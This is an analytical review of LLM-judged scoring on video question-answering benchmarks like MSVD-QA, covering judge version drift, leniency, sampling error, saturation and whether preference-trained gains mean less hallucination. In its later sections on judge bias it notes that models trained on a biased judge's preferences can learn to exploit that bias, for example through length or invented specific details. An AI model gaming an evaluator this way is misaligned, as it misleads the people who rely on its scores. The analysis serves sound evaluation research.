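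### The retirement of the judges

None of the four releases is still available through OpenAI's standard service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down 0301 and 0613 on September 13, 2024. It scheduled the shutdown of 1106 for September 28, 2026, and of 0125 and the bare name "gpt-3.5-turbo" for October 23, 2026. As of November 2026, endoflife.date's volunteer-maintained page *OpenAI API models* lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as ended. The paper by Shin and colleagues, published in October 2026, may be one of the last to use the original judge.

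Microsoft also sold access to these models through Azure, and retired 0301 and 0613 on February 13, 2025, five months after OpenAI did. Its June 2026 list of available models contains no version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI says developers may sometimes be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown by contacting its sales team, but few academic groups are likely to do that to check a table from 2023.

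As a result, nobody can now repeat the grading behind the old tables. A researcher who doubts the 64.9 for Video-ChatGPT can still run the video model, but can't send its answers to any of the judges that might have produced that number. If someone still has the original answers and verdicts, other people can check them by hand. Otherwise, the cause of the discrepancy may never become clear.

Old scores can be converted approximately from one judge release to another. Zhang and colleagues measured average changes from 0301 to 0613 of −9.6 points on MSVD-QA and −13.6 on MSRVTT-QA. Applying these changes to Wu's two LLaVA-1.5 models, which were not included in the averages, predicts their 0613 scores with surprisingly small errors of 0.7 to 1.0 points. The conversion is much less reliable for models whose answers have an unusual style. For the preference-trained LLaVA-Hound, it would be wrong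 by 3.5 points on TGIF-QA. An error of one to three points is acceptable for a rough history of the field, but it is as large as many reported improvements.

No such conversion exists for the judges that researchers will have to use next. OpenAI recommends replacing 0125 with GPT-5.6 Terra, a far more capable model from a later generation. These two models could easily differ more in strictness than two releases of GPT-3.5 do. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 was much stricter than GPT-3.5. To measure the change for these datasets, someone would need to have the new judge grade a large set of answers that have saved GPT-3.5 verdicts.

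Newer benchmarks that depend on a commercial judge face the same problem. OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining releases of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on January 14, 2027.

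## What do scores near the top still tell us?

Even if every researcher had used the same release of GPT-3.5, scores near the top would be hard to interpret. In the 2024 comparison by Xu and colleagues, three video systems with 34-billion-parameter language models score 79.6, 79.9 and 79.9 percent on MSVD-QA. The systems may be equally good at the task, or the grading may hide a difference.

### How leniency shrinks a gap

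Let $a$ be a model's true accuracy, $t$ the share of its right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts. Its judged accuracy is then

$$J = t\,a + f\,(1 - a) = f + (t - f)\,a$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for models $A$ and $B$, the gap between their scores is

$$J_B - J_A = (t - f)(a_B - a_A)$$

Suppose the judge accepts 95 percent of right answers and 25 percent of wrong ones. A 10-point gap in true accuracy then becomes a 7-point gap in scores. A model with a true accuracy of 40 percent scores 53, while one with 80 percent scores 81, so the grading adds 13 points to the first score and only 1 to the second.

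The formula also limits how much grading can shrink a true gap. When $t$ is larger than $f$, judged accuracy must lie between them. GPT-3.5 accepted 29.1 percent of the MSVD-QA answers that Llama 3 gave without seeing the videos, so $f$ was at most 29.1 percent for those answers. For the best systems in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, $t$ must be at least 79.9 percent. If both limits hold for all models, at least half of any true gap remains in the judged scores. This bound is rough because the two results may come from different judge versions and $f$ can vary between models.

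### Rates measured on trivia questions

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) estimated such rates for a range of judges. Nine language models answered the same 400 questions from TriviaQA, a text-only quiz dataset, and both people and the judges graded all the answers. On a sample of 1,200 answers, three human graders agreed with their majority verdict 98.5 percent of the time, so most disagreements between a judge and the human grades are probably the judge's mistakes.

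The study describes each judge by two probabilities. With probability $P_c$ the judge gives the correct verdict. Otherwise it ignores whether the answer is right and says "correct" with probability $P_+$. This means that

$$t = P_c + (1 - P_c)P_+, \qquad f = (1 - P_c)P_+, \qquad t - f = P_c$$

In this model, the measured gap between two systems is $P_c$ times the true gap, while $P_+$ only shifts both scores by the same amount. The table applies the published rates of two judges to two hypothetical systems.

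| Judge | $P_c$ | $P_+$ | Wrong answers accepted | Score at 60% true accuracy | Score at 70% true accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9.0% | 61.2 | 69.9 | 8.7 |
| Llama2-70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 33.7% | 73.3 | 79.9 | 6.6 |

When Llama2-70B doesn't follow the reference answer, it almost always marks the response correct, so a model that answers 70 percent of the questions correctly scores nearly 80 percent. The stronger judge also shrinks the gap between models, but by much less, and its scores stay close to the true ones.

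The human grades provide a check on this model. In a straight-line fit to the nine pairs of judge and human scores, the judge's score rises by 0.75 points per point of human-graded accuracy for Llama2-70B, and by 0.99 for GPT-4 Turbo. Real gaps therefore shrank less than $P_c$ predicts.

The fit also hides large differences between individual models. A lenient judge can widen the gap between two models as well as shrink it. The human graders gave two chat versions of Llama 2 nearly the same accuracy, 56.0 and 56.5 percent, but Llama2-70B, acting as the judge, gave them 67.5 and 74.75 percent. It widened the gap from half a point to more than seven, presumably because it was more lenient towards one model's wrong answers than the other's.

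A consistent error does little harm when ranking models. The containment rule, which accepts an answer if it contains a reference string, scored models about 15 points too low on average, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. The ranking from Llama2-70B's grades had a correlation of 0.84.

Leniency also depends on the type of error. Thakur and colleagues sorted 900 answers from a small Llama model by error type. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3 percent of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9 percent of those that were too vague. At these rates, if a new model replaces ten vague answers in every hundred with exact ones, its true accuracy rises by 10 points, but its judged accuracy rises by only about 3 because the judge had already accepted two thirds of the vague answers. If the new model instead corrects ten answers that named the wrong thing,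 its judged accuracy rises by more than 9 points.

None of these rates come from video questions, and GPT-3.5 was not among the judges. TriviaQA also supplies a list of acceptable answers for each question, whereas MSVD-QA supplies a single one-word answer. The rates illustrate the mechanism, but it would be a mistake to use them in the formula to calculate a model's true accuracy on MSVD-QA.

### The plateau on MSVD-QA

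By 2024, using a larger language model no longer raised the best systems' MSVD-QA scores by much. Xu and colleagues list three systems, each in a 7-billion-parameter and a 34-billion-parameter version. SlowFast-LLaVA and IG-VLM apply an image model to video without further training, while PLLaVA is trained further on video. The table shows the judged accuracy of both versions of each system.

| System | MSVD-QA | MSRVTT-QA | TGIF-QA | ActivityNet-QA |
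|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast-LLaVA | 79.1 → 79.9 (+0.8) | 65.8 → 67.4 (+1.6) | 78.7 → 80.6 (+1.9) | 55.5 → 59.2 (+3.7) |
| IG-VLM | 78.8 → 79.6 (+0.8) | 63.7 → 62.4 (−1.3) | 73.0 → 79.1 (+6.1) | 54.3 → 58.4 (+4.1) |
| PLLaVA | 76.6 → 79.9 (+3.3) | 62.0 → 68.7 (+6.7) | 77.5 → 80.6 (+3.1) | 56.3 → 60.9 (+4.6) |

The larger versions are clearly better at some things. The larger SlowFast-LLaVA gains 7.8 points on NExT-QA and 8.6 points on EgoSchema, two multiple-choice datasets that need no judge. Its score on MSVD-QA barely improves.

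But the three scores just below 80 are weaker evidence of a limit than they look. SlowFast-LLaVA and IG-VLM both run the same image model, LLaVA-NeXT, so they are likely to fail on many of the same clips. Both sizes of all three systems also use the same type of image encoder, CLIP-L. A bigger language model can reason better about the encoder's output, but it can't recover an object that the encoder missed, and most MSVD-QA questions only require naming something visible. PLLaVA's smaller version scored lower than the other two, at 76.6 percent, and its larger version gained 3.3 points, so the dataset could still register an improvement at that level. It is also unclear which release of the judge produced the PLLaVA and IG-VLM scores.

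The newest published results are no higher. Pan and colleagues' best configuration reached 79.1 percent in March 2026. *GOPAgen* (2026), a paper on a system for long videos, reports 77.5 percent for the part that describes motion. This is the highest MSVD-QA score in the paper's comparison, which leaves out the scores near 80 from 2024.

That comparison also seems to mix scoring methods. According to the paper, the evaluation uses multiple-choice questions. But the accuracies for Video-LLaVA (70.7) and MovieChat (75.2) match their published judged scores. MSVD-QA has no answer options of its own, and picking from a list is usually easier than answering freely, so the 77.5 may not be comparable with the rest of the column.

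A higher score may still be possible, even though none has appeared in these comparisons for two years. The papers test open models that are small by 2026 standards, and they weren't written to break the record on MSVD-QA.

### What remains when most of the video is gone

If a model scores almost as well with very little of the video, the dataset can't be testing much that requires the whole video. Wu gave LLaVA-1.5 between 1 and 100 frames per clip and averaged the frames' features, so the language model always received the same amount of visual input. GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 graded the answers.

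| Frames, averaged | MSVD-QA | ActivityNet-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.9% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 49.2% |
| 100 | 67.3% | 46.2% |

A single frame is almost as good as four on MSVD-QA. This is plausible for ten-second clips and questions like "what is a man slicing?", but Wu also suspects that averaging damages the features, which would cancel out some of the benefit of more frames. More frames did help when the model received eight of them one after another instead of averaged, each with half the usual detail, but accuracy rose only 2.3 points over a single frame, to 71.2 percent.

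The ActivityNet-QA column is another reason for caution. Its videos average three minutes, yet the best score came from using one frame. A flat curve can evidently occur without short clips or scores near a ceiling.

Removing detail within the frames can lower accuracy far more. Wu also tried averaging each frame into a single unit of visual input, and accuracy on MSVD-QA fell 22 points to 47.4 percent. The reported mean judge score fell only from 3.74 to 3.64, which is hard to reconcile with that drop, so one of these numbers may be a misprint.

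Shin and colleagues removed detail more selectively, and discarding over 93 percent of the visual tokens lowered Video-LLaVA's score on MSVD-QA by only 3.5 points. FastV, an older method, kept the same number of tokens but chose them differently, and accuracy fell from 69.8 to 38.0 percent on MSVD-QA and from 56.7 to 19.3 percent on MSRVTT-QA. The judged score therefore does drop when a model loses the evidence it needs. A few well-chosen tokens are apparently enough to recognize the object or action in question.

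Models also keep most of their accuracy on other video benchmarks after this kind of pruning. *KiToke* (2026) keeps 98.5 percent of a model's average accuracy over four benchmarks with 10 percent of the tokens, and 89.2 percent with 1 percent. *Rethinking Visual Token Compression for Video Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three models keep between 94.8 and 97.9 percent of their performance with 10 percent of the tokens. Video-LLaVA similarly keeps 95 percent of its MSVD-QA score with under 7 percent of its tokens, so its robustness to pruning is not specific evidence of lenient grading or saturation.

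However, leniency makes the percentages look better. A model can earn part of its score by guessing, and the judge accepts some wrong answers, so even a model that sees no video can score above zero. By this measure, Llama 3, which scores 29.1 percent without any video, would keep 42 percent of Video-LLaVA's performance.

These experiments amount to a check that *Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) recommends for any metric, which is to change something known to affect the model's behavior and see whether the score moves. In the paper's own tests, giving video agents the right part of a long video instead of a random part raised accuracy by about 17 points, but an automatic measure of hallucination stayed near 100 percent. Gong, Sun and Liu think the agents' long answers contained so many claims that the measure almost always flagged at least one. Judged accuracy on MSVD-QA passes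 the test for severe damage to the input, but that doesn't mean it can separate two good models.

### How large is the sampling error?

A different set of test questions would give slightly different scores. For $n$ independent questions and a score $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a score of 80 percent on the 13,157 test questions of MSVD-QA, this is 0.35 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 0.49 points, so a gap of less than about 1.0 point could be chance at the usual 95 percent level.

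But the questions are not independent, since they come from only about 500 clips. If a model mistakes an onion for an apple, it may get "what is a man slicing?", "what is a person cutting?" and several other questions wrong at once. The standard error then becomes approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

where $m$ is the number of questions per clip and $\rho$ is the correlation between a model's results on two questions about the same clip. With $\rho = 0$ the formula reduces to the simple one. With $\rho = 1$, the extra questions about a clip would add no information at all.

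Nobody seems to have published $\rho$ for MSVD-QA, but results from Gong and colleagues allow a rough estimate for another dataset. They tested agents on 2,522 questions about 227 videos and calculated intervals by repeatedly drawing whole videos at random, which preserves the correlation. These intervals are on average about 18 percent wider than the simple formula gives, which implies a $\rho$ of about 0.04. The value for MSVD-QA is probably higher, because its clips last only seconds and the questions about each clip come from many captions of the same event.

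| Assumed $\rho$ | Standard error of a score of 80% | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 points | 1.0 point |
| 0.04 | 0.49 points | 1.4 points |
| 0.2 | 0.85 points | 2.4 points |

By any of these standards, SlowFast-LLaVA's gain of 0.8 points on MSVD-QA could be chance. Xu and colleagues also report using the validation split, which has roughly half as many questions and would make the required gaps about 1.4 times as large. The gain of 3.7 points on ActivityNet-QA exceeds the required gap, which would be 2.6 points even if $\rho$ were 0.2, given ten questions per video and about 8,000 in total.

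These thresholds are somewhat too strict because they treat the two models' results as unrelated. Both models answer the same questions, and a clip that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so some of the chance variation cancels out in the gap between their scores. If $d$ is the share of questions on which their verdicts differ and $\Delta$ is the gap, the standard error of the gap for independent questions is $\sqrt{(d - \Delta^2)/n}$. If the verdicts differ on 15 percent of questions, a gap of 0.7 points would be enough before any correction for clips. The published tables don't contain the question-by-question verdicts for both models that this formula requires.

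More questions wouldn't correct a judge's bias toward one model's way of answering. In the TriviaQA study, such a bias made a difference of about seven points, much more than the sampling error on MSVD-QA. A three-point lead between two models that phrase their answers alike is therefore better evidence of higher accuracy than a five-point lead between a terse model and a wordy one.

### Is MSVD-QA saturated?

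*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are that close but not near the maximum, the paper calls this stagnation, which better models may later end.

Their saturation index takes the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$ and compares the gap with its standard error:

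$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right)$$

An index near 1 means the top five models are indistinguishable. Of the 60 text-only benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study classes as high or very high. The index tended to be higher for older benchmarks and lower for those with larger test sets. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less likely to have a high index than multiple-choice ones.

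MSVD-QA was not in the study, but we can calculate its index from published scores. The five best scores in the table by Xu and colleagues range from 78.8 to 79.9 percent. The index depends heavily on how many independent questions one assumes.

| How to count the 13,157 questions | Effective number | Index | Class in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, the study's default | 115 | 0.96 | very high |
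| Corrected for clips, $\rho = 0.2$ | 2,200 | 0.44 | moderate |
| Corrected for clips, $\rho = 0.04$ | 6,600 | 0.09 | low |
| All independent | 13,157 | 0.01 | very low |

Akhtar and colleagues use the square root to keep very large test sets from dominating their comparison. That is reasonable for ranking benchmarks, and they found the order changes little with other choices. But fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same class when they counted all questions fully. For a single benchmark, the label "very high" therefore depends more on the square root than on the data. Comparing datasets is more useful. With the same default, the index is 0.55 for ActivityNet-QA and 0.09 for MSRVTT-QA, so the top scores are much more tightly packed on MSVD-QA.

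The index uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It also doesn't account for uncertainty from the grader. Akhtar and colleagues themselves say that a judge's scores need their own variance estimate. The five MSVD-QA scores probably don't come from the same judge version either.

Tightly packed scores on a flawed dataset can mislead people into thinking that a question about what models can do is settled. Akhtar and Reuel's slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) call saturation on a benchmark with known validity issues "the worst case" for this reason.

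### Mastery, bad references or leniency

Scores may have plateaued because the models had nearly mastered the task. A score of 80 percent doesn't rule this out, since people can also score far below 100 on a video benchmark. On *EG-VQA* (2026), which asks for answers backed by evidence from the video, people score 56.7 percent under strict grading and 71.0 percent under relaxed grading. We can't test this explanation directly without a figure for human accuracy on MSVD-QA.

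Scores on the other datasets make it less likely that the models have mastered naming what is in a short clip. The same program generated the questions for MSRVTT-QA from the same kind of captions, but the three larger systems scored only 62 to 69 percent there. Longer clips and worse references could explain some of the difference, but it should have been smaller if the models had mastered the task.

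Bad references could instead cap the score. If a share $w$ of the references is wrong and the judge accepts a true answer on those items with probability $g$, a perfect model scores

$$J_{\max} = (1 - w)\,t + w\,g$$

With $t = 0.96$, $g = 0$ and the 12 percent of wrong references found in the small audit of MSRVTT-QA, the ceiling is 84.5 percent. If about 17 percent of the references were wrong, which is plausible for MSVD-QA, the ceiling would be 80 percent.

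But 80 percent can't be a fixed ceiling for the dataset. Wu's LLaVA-1.5, an older and weaker model than those Xu and colleagues compared, scored 82.4 percent with the first release of GPT-3.5-turbo as judge. A judged score above 85 percent would be further evidence against a fixed ceiling. With $t = 0.96$, it would mean that at most about 11 percent of the references can be wrong, unless the judge accepts many answers that don't match them or the model repeats the caption writers' mistakes. But a more lenient judge could also produce such a score, so it wouldn't show that the model's visual recognition is better.

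Leniency surely compresses the scores, but it probably isn't the only cause of the plateau. If grading preserves at least half of a true gap, SlowFast-LLaVA's gain of 0.8 points corresponds to a true gain of at most 1.6 points. Sampling error raises this limit to about 4 points, even with the low value of $\rho$. Leniency could hide more than that if the larger model mainly replaced vague answers with exact ones, since such improvements barely raise the score.

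The 2024 plateau probably has two causes. Wrong references and lenient grading narrow the range in which good models can differ, and systems that share an image encoder, and often the same underlying model, score close together within that range. If so, progress stalled among closely related systems, and a model with a better image encoder could still score higher. We can't tell from the published scores how much each cause contributes, because nobody has released human grades for these systems' answers.

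## Can a higher judged score show that preference training reduced hallucination?

Preference training raised LLaVA-Hound's accuracy on MSVD-QA from 75.7 to 80.7 percent, with gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 as the judge. Sampling error is unlikely to produce a gain of 5.0 points, even after allowing for related questions about the same clip. Zhang and colleagues designed the training to discourage answers that don't fit the video, but the higher score alone doesn't show that the model hallucinates less. When another group trained a different model on the same preference data, its reported MSVD-QA score rose while its results on two direct tests of hallucination got worse.

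### How ChatGPT's scores became training data

Zhang and colleagues started from Video-LLaVA. They first trained it on captions that GPT-4V had written for 900,000 videos, using ten frames from each. They then trained it on 240,000 question-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written from some of these captions, along with image data. This produced the supervised model. To make pairs for the preference training, they took these steps:

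1. They drew 20,000 questions at random, and the supervised model wrote six answers to each.
2. ChatGPT read the question, the reference answer, the GPT-4V caption and one of the model's answers. It wrote an explanation and gave the answer a score from 1 to 5 for factual agreement and overall quality.
3. For each question, they picked one answer at random from those that scored 3 or more and one from those that scored less. If all six answers fell on the same side, they dropped the question.

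About 17,000 pairs remained. The scoring cost less than $20, while an earlier project had paid $3,000 for 10,000 human preferences.

DPO then changes the model so as to lower this loss, averaged over the pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid v, x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid v, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid v, x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid v, x)}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the video, $x$ the question, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability the model in training assigns to an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability the supervised model assigns to it. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, whatever the reason for ChatGPT's preference. If the preferred answers tend to be more accurate, but also longer or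 more confident, the model can learn any of these traits.

ChatGPT never saw the videos, so a true detail missing from the caption could lower an answer's score. As a check, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4V score answers from the frames themselves, for 490 videos with two answers each. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47. Excluding ties, GPT-4V and ChatGPT agreed on the better answer in more than 70 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This agreement is useful but moderate, and the check isn't fully independent because GPT-4V also wrote the captions.

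### The gain under three judge releases

The next table shows the accuracy of the supervised model and of the preference-trained model, with the gain in brackets.

| Dataset | Judge 0301 | Judge 0613 | Judge 1106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD-QA | 85.65 → 88.50 (+2.85) | 75.70 → 80.73 (+5.03) | 81.09 → 86.05 (+4.96) |
| MSRVTT-QA | 73.85 → 82.10 (+8.25) | 58.73 → 70.15 (+11.42) | 64.13 → 76.75 (+12.62) |
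| TGIF-QA | 64.98 → 75.48 (+10.50) | 53.51 → 61.38 (+7.87) | 58.05 → 70.02 (+11.97) |

All nine gains are positive, and the mean judge score also rises in all nine cases, so the improvement isn't specific to one release. The model also doesn't seem to have merely learned the preferences of 0301, the release that scored the training pairs. If it had, we would expect the largest gain under 0301, but the average gain there is 7.2 points, compared with 8.1 under 0613 and 9.9 under 1106. The comparison slightly favors the other releases, because 0301 had already accepted more of the supervised model's answers, which left less room for the score to rise.

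That lack of room explains the small MSVD-QA gain under 0301 quite well. The training removed about a fifth of the "no" verdicts under both 0301 and 0613, but 0301 had given far fewer of them. On TGIF-QA, however, the strictest judge, 0613, shows the smallest gain. The training removed only 17 percent of its "no" verdicts, against 30 percent for 0301 and 29 percent for 1106. A lack of room near the top of the scale can't produce that result. The releases apparently react differently to something in the trained model's answers, possibly their wording.

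Agreement among three releases of GPT-3.5 is some evidence of a real improvement. The evidence would be stronger if the judges were less closely related, because comparing their scores can't reveal a bias that all three share.

### What a one-word reference misses

Many wrong short answers are hallucinations, so a real gain in accuracy means fewer hallucinations. This is the best reason to treat MSVD-QA as evidence about hallucination at all.

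However, the reference covers only what the question asks about. Zhang and colleagues warn that one-word references "hinder the evaluation of crucial aspects like helpfulness and hallucination detection". In one of their examples, the supervised model describes the first half of a video correctly but adds the phrase "I'm not scared of space", which does not occur in the video. The preference-trained model gives a more accurate answer. A judge with only a one-word reference can't check the added phrase, so the score may not reflect an improvement like this one.

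The score can also rise when hallucination gets worse. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly but adds an invented detail to 10 of those answers. After training, it answers 75 correctly but adds an invented detail to 30 of them. If the judge only checks for the reference word, the score rises by five points. But the number of answers containing a false statement, including the wrong answers, rises from 40 to 55.

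The caption-based questions in MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA are also poorly suited to eliciting hallucinations. For example, "what is a man slicing?" already implies that the video shows a man slicing something. Hardly any of the questions are about an object that is absent from the video.

### A replacement test with longer answers

To avoid one-word reference answers, Zhang and colleagues generated new questions and longer answers from GPT-4V captions of videos in the same datasets. ChatGPT graded the models' answers with access to the caption, and a score of 3 or more counted as correct. Preference training raised accuracy from 67.0 to 73.6 percent on the MSVD videos, from 57.8 to 68.3 on MSR-VTT and from 66.1 to 74.0 on TGIF.

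A judge with a detailed caption can catch some invented details that a judge with a one-word answer can't. But this judge was gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, which Zhang and colleagues chose because the same release had labeled the training data. The test also used the same cutoff of 3 and the same source of captions. DPO had trained the model to give answers that score above 3 under almost exactly this procedure. The test shows that this skill carried over to new videos, but it can't show that the model's answers became more accurate.

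The mean scores suggest that the accuracy gains on MSVD and TGIF overstate how much the answers improved, even by the judge's own standard. On MSVD, the share of answers scoring at least 3 rose by 6.65 percentage points. If scores are whole numbers, each additional answer that reached 3 gained at least one point, which alone would raise the mean by 0.067. The mean rose by only 0.03, from 3.09 to 3.12, so other answers must have lost points. The same is true on TGIF, where accuracy rose by 7.9 points and the mean by 0.05. On the other five video sets in the test, the mean rose by more than the minimum implied by the accuracy gain.

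### Two direct tests of hallucination

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VistaDPO*, compared judged scores with results on two hallucination tests, VideoHallucer and EventHallusion. They tested two kinds of preference training on PLLaVA and Video-LLaVA. Hound-DPO uses LLaVA-Hound's preference data. VistaDPO, their own method, uses about 7,200 questions, each with a correct answer, a wrong answer that fits the scene and a wrong answer unrelated to it. VistaDPO also trains the model to tell the right video, segment or object from a wrong one.

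| Model | MSVD-QA | ActivityNet-QA | VideoHallucer, overall | EventHallusion, yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLLaVA | 76.6 | 56.3 | 38.1 | 60.6 |
| PLLaVA with Hound-DPO | 82.3 | 54.7 | 36.2 | 45.7 |
| PLLaVA with VistaDPO | 86.4 | 59.1 | 57.8 | 68.9 |
| Video-LLaVA | 71.8 | 45.3 | 17.8 | 45.9 |
| Video-LLaVA with Hound-DPO | 80.7 | 40.9 | 29.5 | 33.3 |
| Video-LLaVA with VistaDPO | 85.3 | 55.0 | 54.3 | 67.2 |

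Hound-DPO raised PLLaVA's score on MSVD-QA by 5.7 points but lowered its scores on two hallucination tests, by 1.9 points on VideoHallucer and 14.9 on EventHallusion. It raised Video-LLaVA's score on VideoHallucer by 11.7 points but lowered its score on EventHallusion by 12.6. VistaDPO raised all the scores for both models.

The MSVD-QA score rose in all four cases, whether or not the model did better on the hallucination tests, so a rise alone is very weak evidence that hallucination fell. The size of the gain may be more informative, since ranking the four cases by it gives the same order as ranking them by their change on VideoHallucer or on EventHallusion. But there are only four cases, and the two largest gains both came from VistaDPO.

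The direct tests also need some interpretation. VideoHallucer pairs a basic question about the video with a question about invented content, and a model gets credit in the overall score only if it answers both correctly. Video-LLaVA answered 95.1 percent of the basic questions correctly but only 20.3 percent of those about invented content, which suggests that it said "yes" to nearly everything. After Hound-DPO training, the figures were 83.4 and 43.0 percent. Some of that change could come from saying "no" more often, but extra "no" answers given at random would move the average of the two figures towards 50 percent. The average instead rose from 57.7 to 63.2 percent, so at least some of the improvement seems real. For PLLaVA, the same average fell from 65.3 to 63.7 percent.

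On EventHallusion, Hound-DPO's losses come entirely from one group of questions, labeled "mix". Video-LLaVA's accuracy on that group dropped from 57.5 to 15.5 percent, while its accuracy on the two other groups rose. If most of the right answers in the "mix" group are "yes", a new tendency to say "no" could explain the drop. The drop would then reflect how the model answers yes-or-no questions more than what it invents when it describes a video. In Huang and colleagues' table, Hound-DPO slightly improved the models' descriptions on EventHallusion, from 6.1 to 9.8 percent for PLLaVA and from 7.6 to 9.5 percent for Video-LLaVA, although they write that it weakened them.

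### The baselines in the VistaDPO comparison

The judged scores in this comparison are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. Huang and colleagues don't state which judge release they used. Their MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA and TGIF-QA scores for Video-LLaVA and its Hound-DPO version are identical to those Zhang and colleagues obtained with the 0613 release, so Huang and colleagues presumably copied them. PLLaVA's four scores match those in older tables. If so, the remaining results, including both MSVD-QA scores for VistaDPO, are new and may come from a different judge.

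Changing the judge model's release can move an MSVD-QA score by two to ten points, so PLLaVA's 5.7-point gain with Hound-DPO could be partly or wholly an effect of the judge. The gain could also be an underestimate if the baseline was too high. On TGIF-QA, the copied baseline for PLLaVA is 77.5 percent, but Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *ISR-DPO*, got 57.9 percent when they ran the model. The most striking counterexample to using judged scores as evidence about hallucination therefore depends on an uncertain judged gain.

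Video-LLaVA's 8.9-point gain has a different flaw, because only part of it comes from preference training. The model in that row is apparently LLaVA-Hound itself, which had also gone through caption training and supervised training. Those two stages account for about 4 of the points, and preference training for the other 5. The row's results on the hallucination tests could also mix the effects of all three stages.

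VistaDPO's training videos come from the validation sets of 14 datasets, including MSVD, MSR-VTT and ActivityNet-QA. Some of its gain on these datasets could come from familiarity with their clips and questions. The problem would be worse if Huang and colleagues also tested on the validation sets, as some other groups do.

### Could a change of style raise the score?

The earlier calculations with judged accuracy assumed that the judge is equally lenient towards both models. Preference training could break this assumption, because it changes how a model writes as well as what it gets right. Suppose that true accuracy stays at 60 percent and that the judge accepts 98 percent of right answers both before and after training. The new style, however, raises the share of wrong answers that it accepts from 20 to 40 percent. Then judged accuracy changes from

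$$0.98 \cdot 0.60 + 0.20 \cdot 0.40 = 0.668 \quad \text{to} \quad 0.98 \cdot 0.60 + 0.40 \cdot 0.40 = 0.748$$

The model appears to gain eight points without answering one more question correctly. More generally, if $a$ is true accuracy before training, $\Delta a$ its change, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f_0$ and $f_1$ the shares of wrong answers that it accepts before and after, the measured gain is

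$$\Delta J = (t - f_1)\,\Delta a + (1 - a)(f_1 - f_0)$$

The first term is the real improvement, reduced by the judge's leniency. The second comes from style alone. A longer answer could raise $f$ because it mentions more things, any of which may seem close enough to the reference. Style can also raise $t$, for example if training stops a model from writing garbled sentences that the judge used to reject. That gain would be deserved, but it would not mean that the model recognizes more of what is in the video.

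LLaVA-Hound's gains seem more likely to come from a mixture of real improvement and greater leniency than from style alone. If 40 percent of answers were wrong, style alone could explain the gain of 5.0 points on MSVD-QA only if $f$ rose by 12.6 points, and the gain of 11.4 points on MSRVTT-QA only if $f$ rose by nearly 29. If fewer answers were wrong, $f$ would have to rise even more. These are big changes for a short round of extra training. However, there seem to be no measurements of $f$ before and after training for this model, or figures for the length of its answers.

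Studies of other models show that preference training can make answers longer or shorter. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) measured a small increase of 2.2 words, to an average of 34.9, in models that both interpret and generate images. Longer answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.50 within the trained model), and the study concludes that length explains part of the improvement in question answering. However, its score measured overlap in content and did not use a lenient judge. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a study of text models, ordinary DPO cut answers from 28 words to 15. Many of the rejected answers were long, so the training taught the model to stop giving reasons. Determining whether DPO made LLaVA-Hound wordier therefore requires looking at its answers.

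There is better evidence that language models favor long answers. In an experiment reported in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 preferred long answers more than people did. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) list twelve biases of judges in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, including preferences for length, confident wording, and specific details such as exact numbers. They warn that a model trained on a biased judge's preferences can learn to exploit the bias. The preference for specific details is a particular concern here because invented details are often specific.

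### Nine rounds of preference training

Ahn and colleagues saw this problem in video models. They started from LLaVA-Hound's supervised model and preference data. In each further round, the model wrote two answers to each of 17,000 questions, chose the better one and trained on that choice. One of their examples asks why a video recommends lip gloss over lipstick. The model's answer grew from a single sentence of 21 words after the first round to more than 100 words after the ninth. The longer answer improves on the first by quoting the on-screen text that contains the reason, but it also adds assumptions about what the video is promoting. Ahn and colleagues call this "verbosity hallucination". A judge that compared the long answer with a short reference would probably accept it despite the padding.

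To fix this, they give the model a written description of the video when it chooses between its answers. With this change, the model wrote shorter answers than with plain self-training, and its choices agreed with human choices 75 percent of the time instead of 59. It also scored slightly higher after nine rounds, with 80.4 percent against 78.7 on MSVD videos in the long-answer test, so longer answers evidently don't always score higher.

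On the ordinary MSVD-QA questions, the improved method's score rose from 80.1 percent after the first round to 85.8 after the ninth, and on MSRVTT-QA it rose from 69.8 to 78.7. Human ratings suggest that the model got better at judging its own answers. But these ratings measured how well the model picks the better of two answers, not how many false statements remain in the answers it gives.

### Tests where wording matters less

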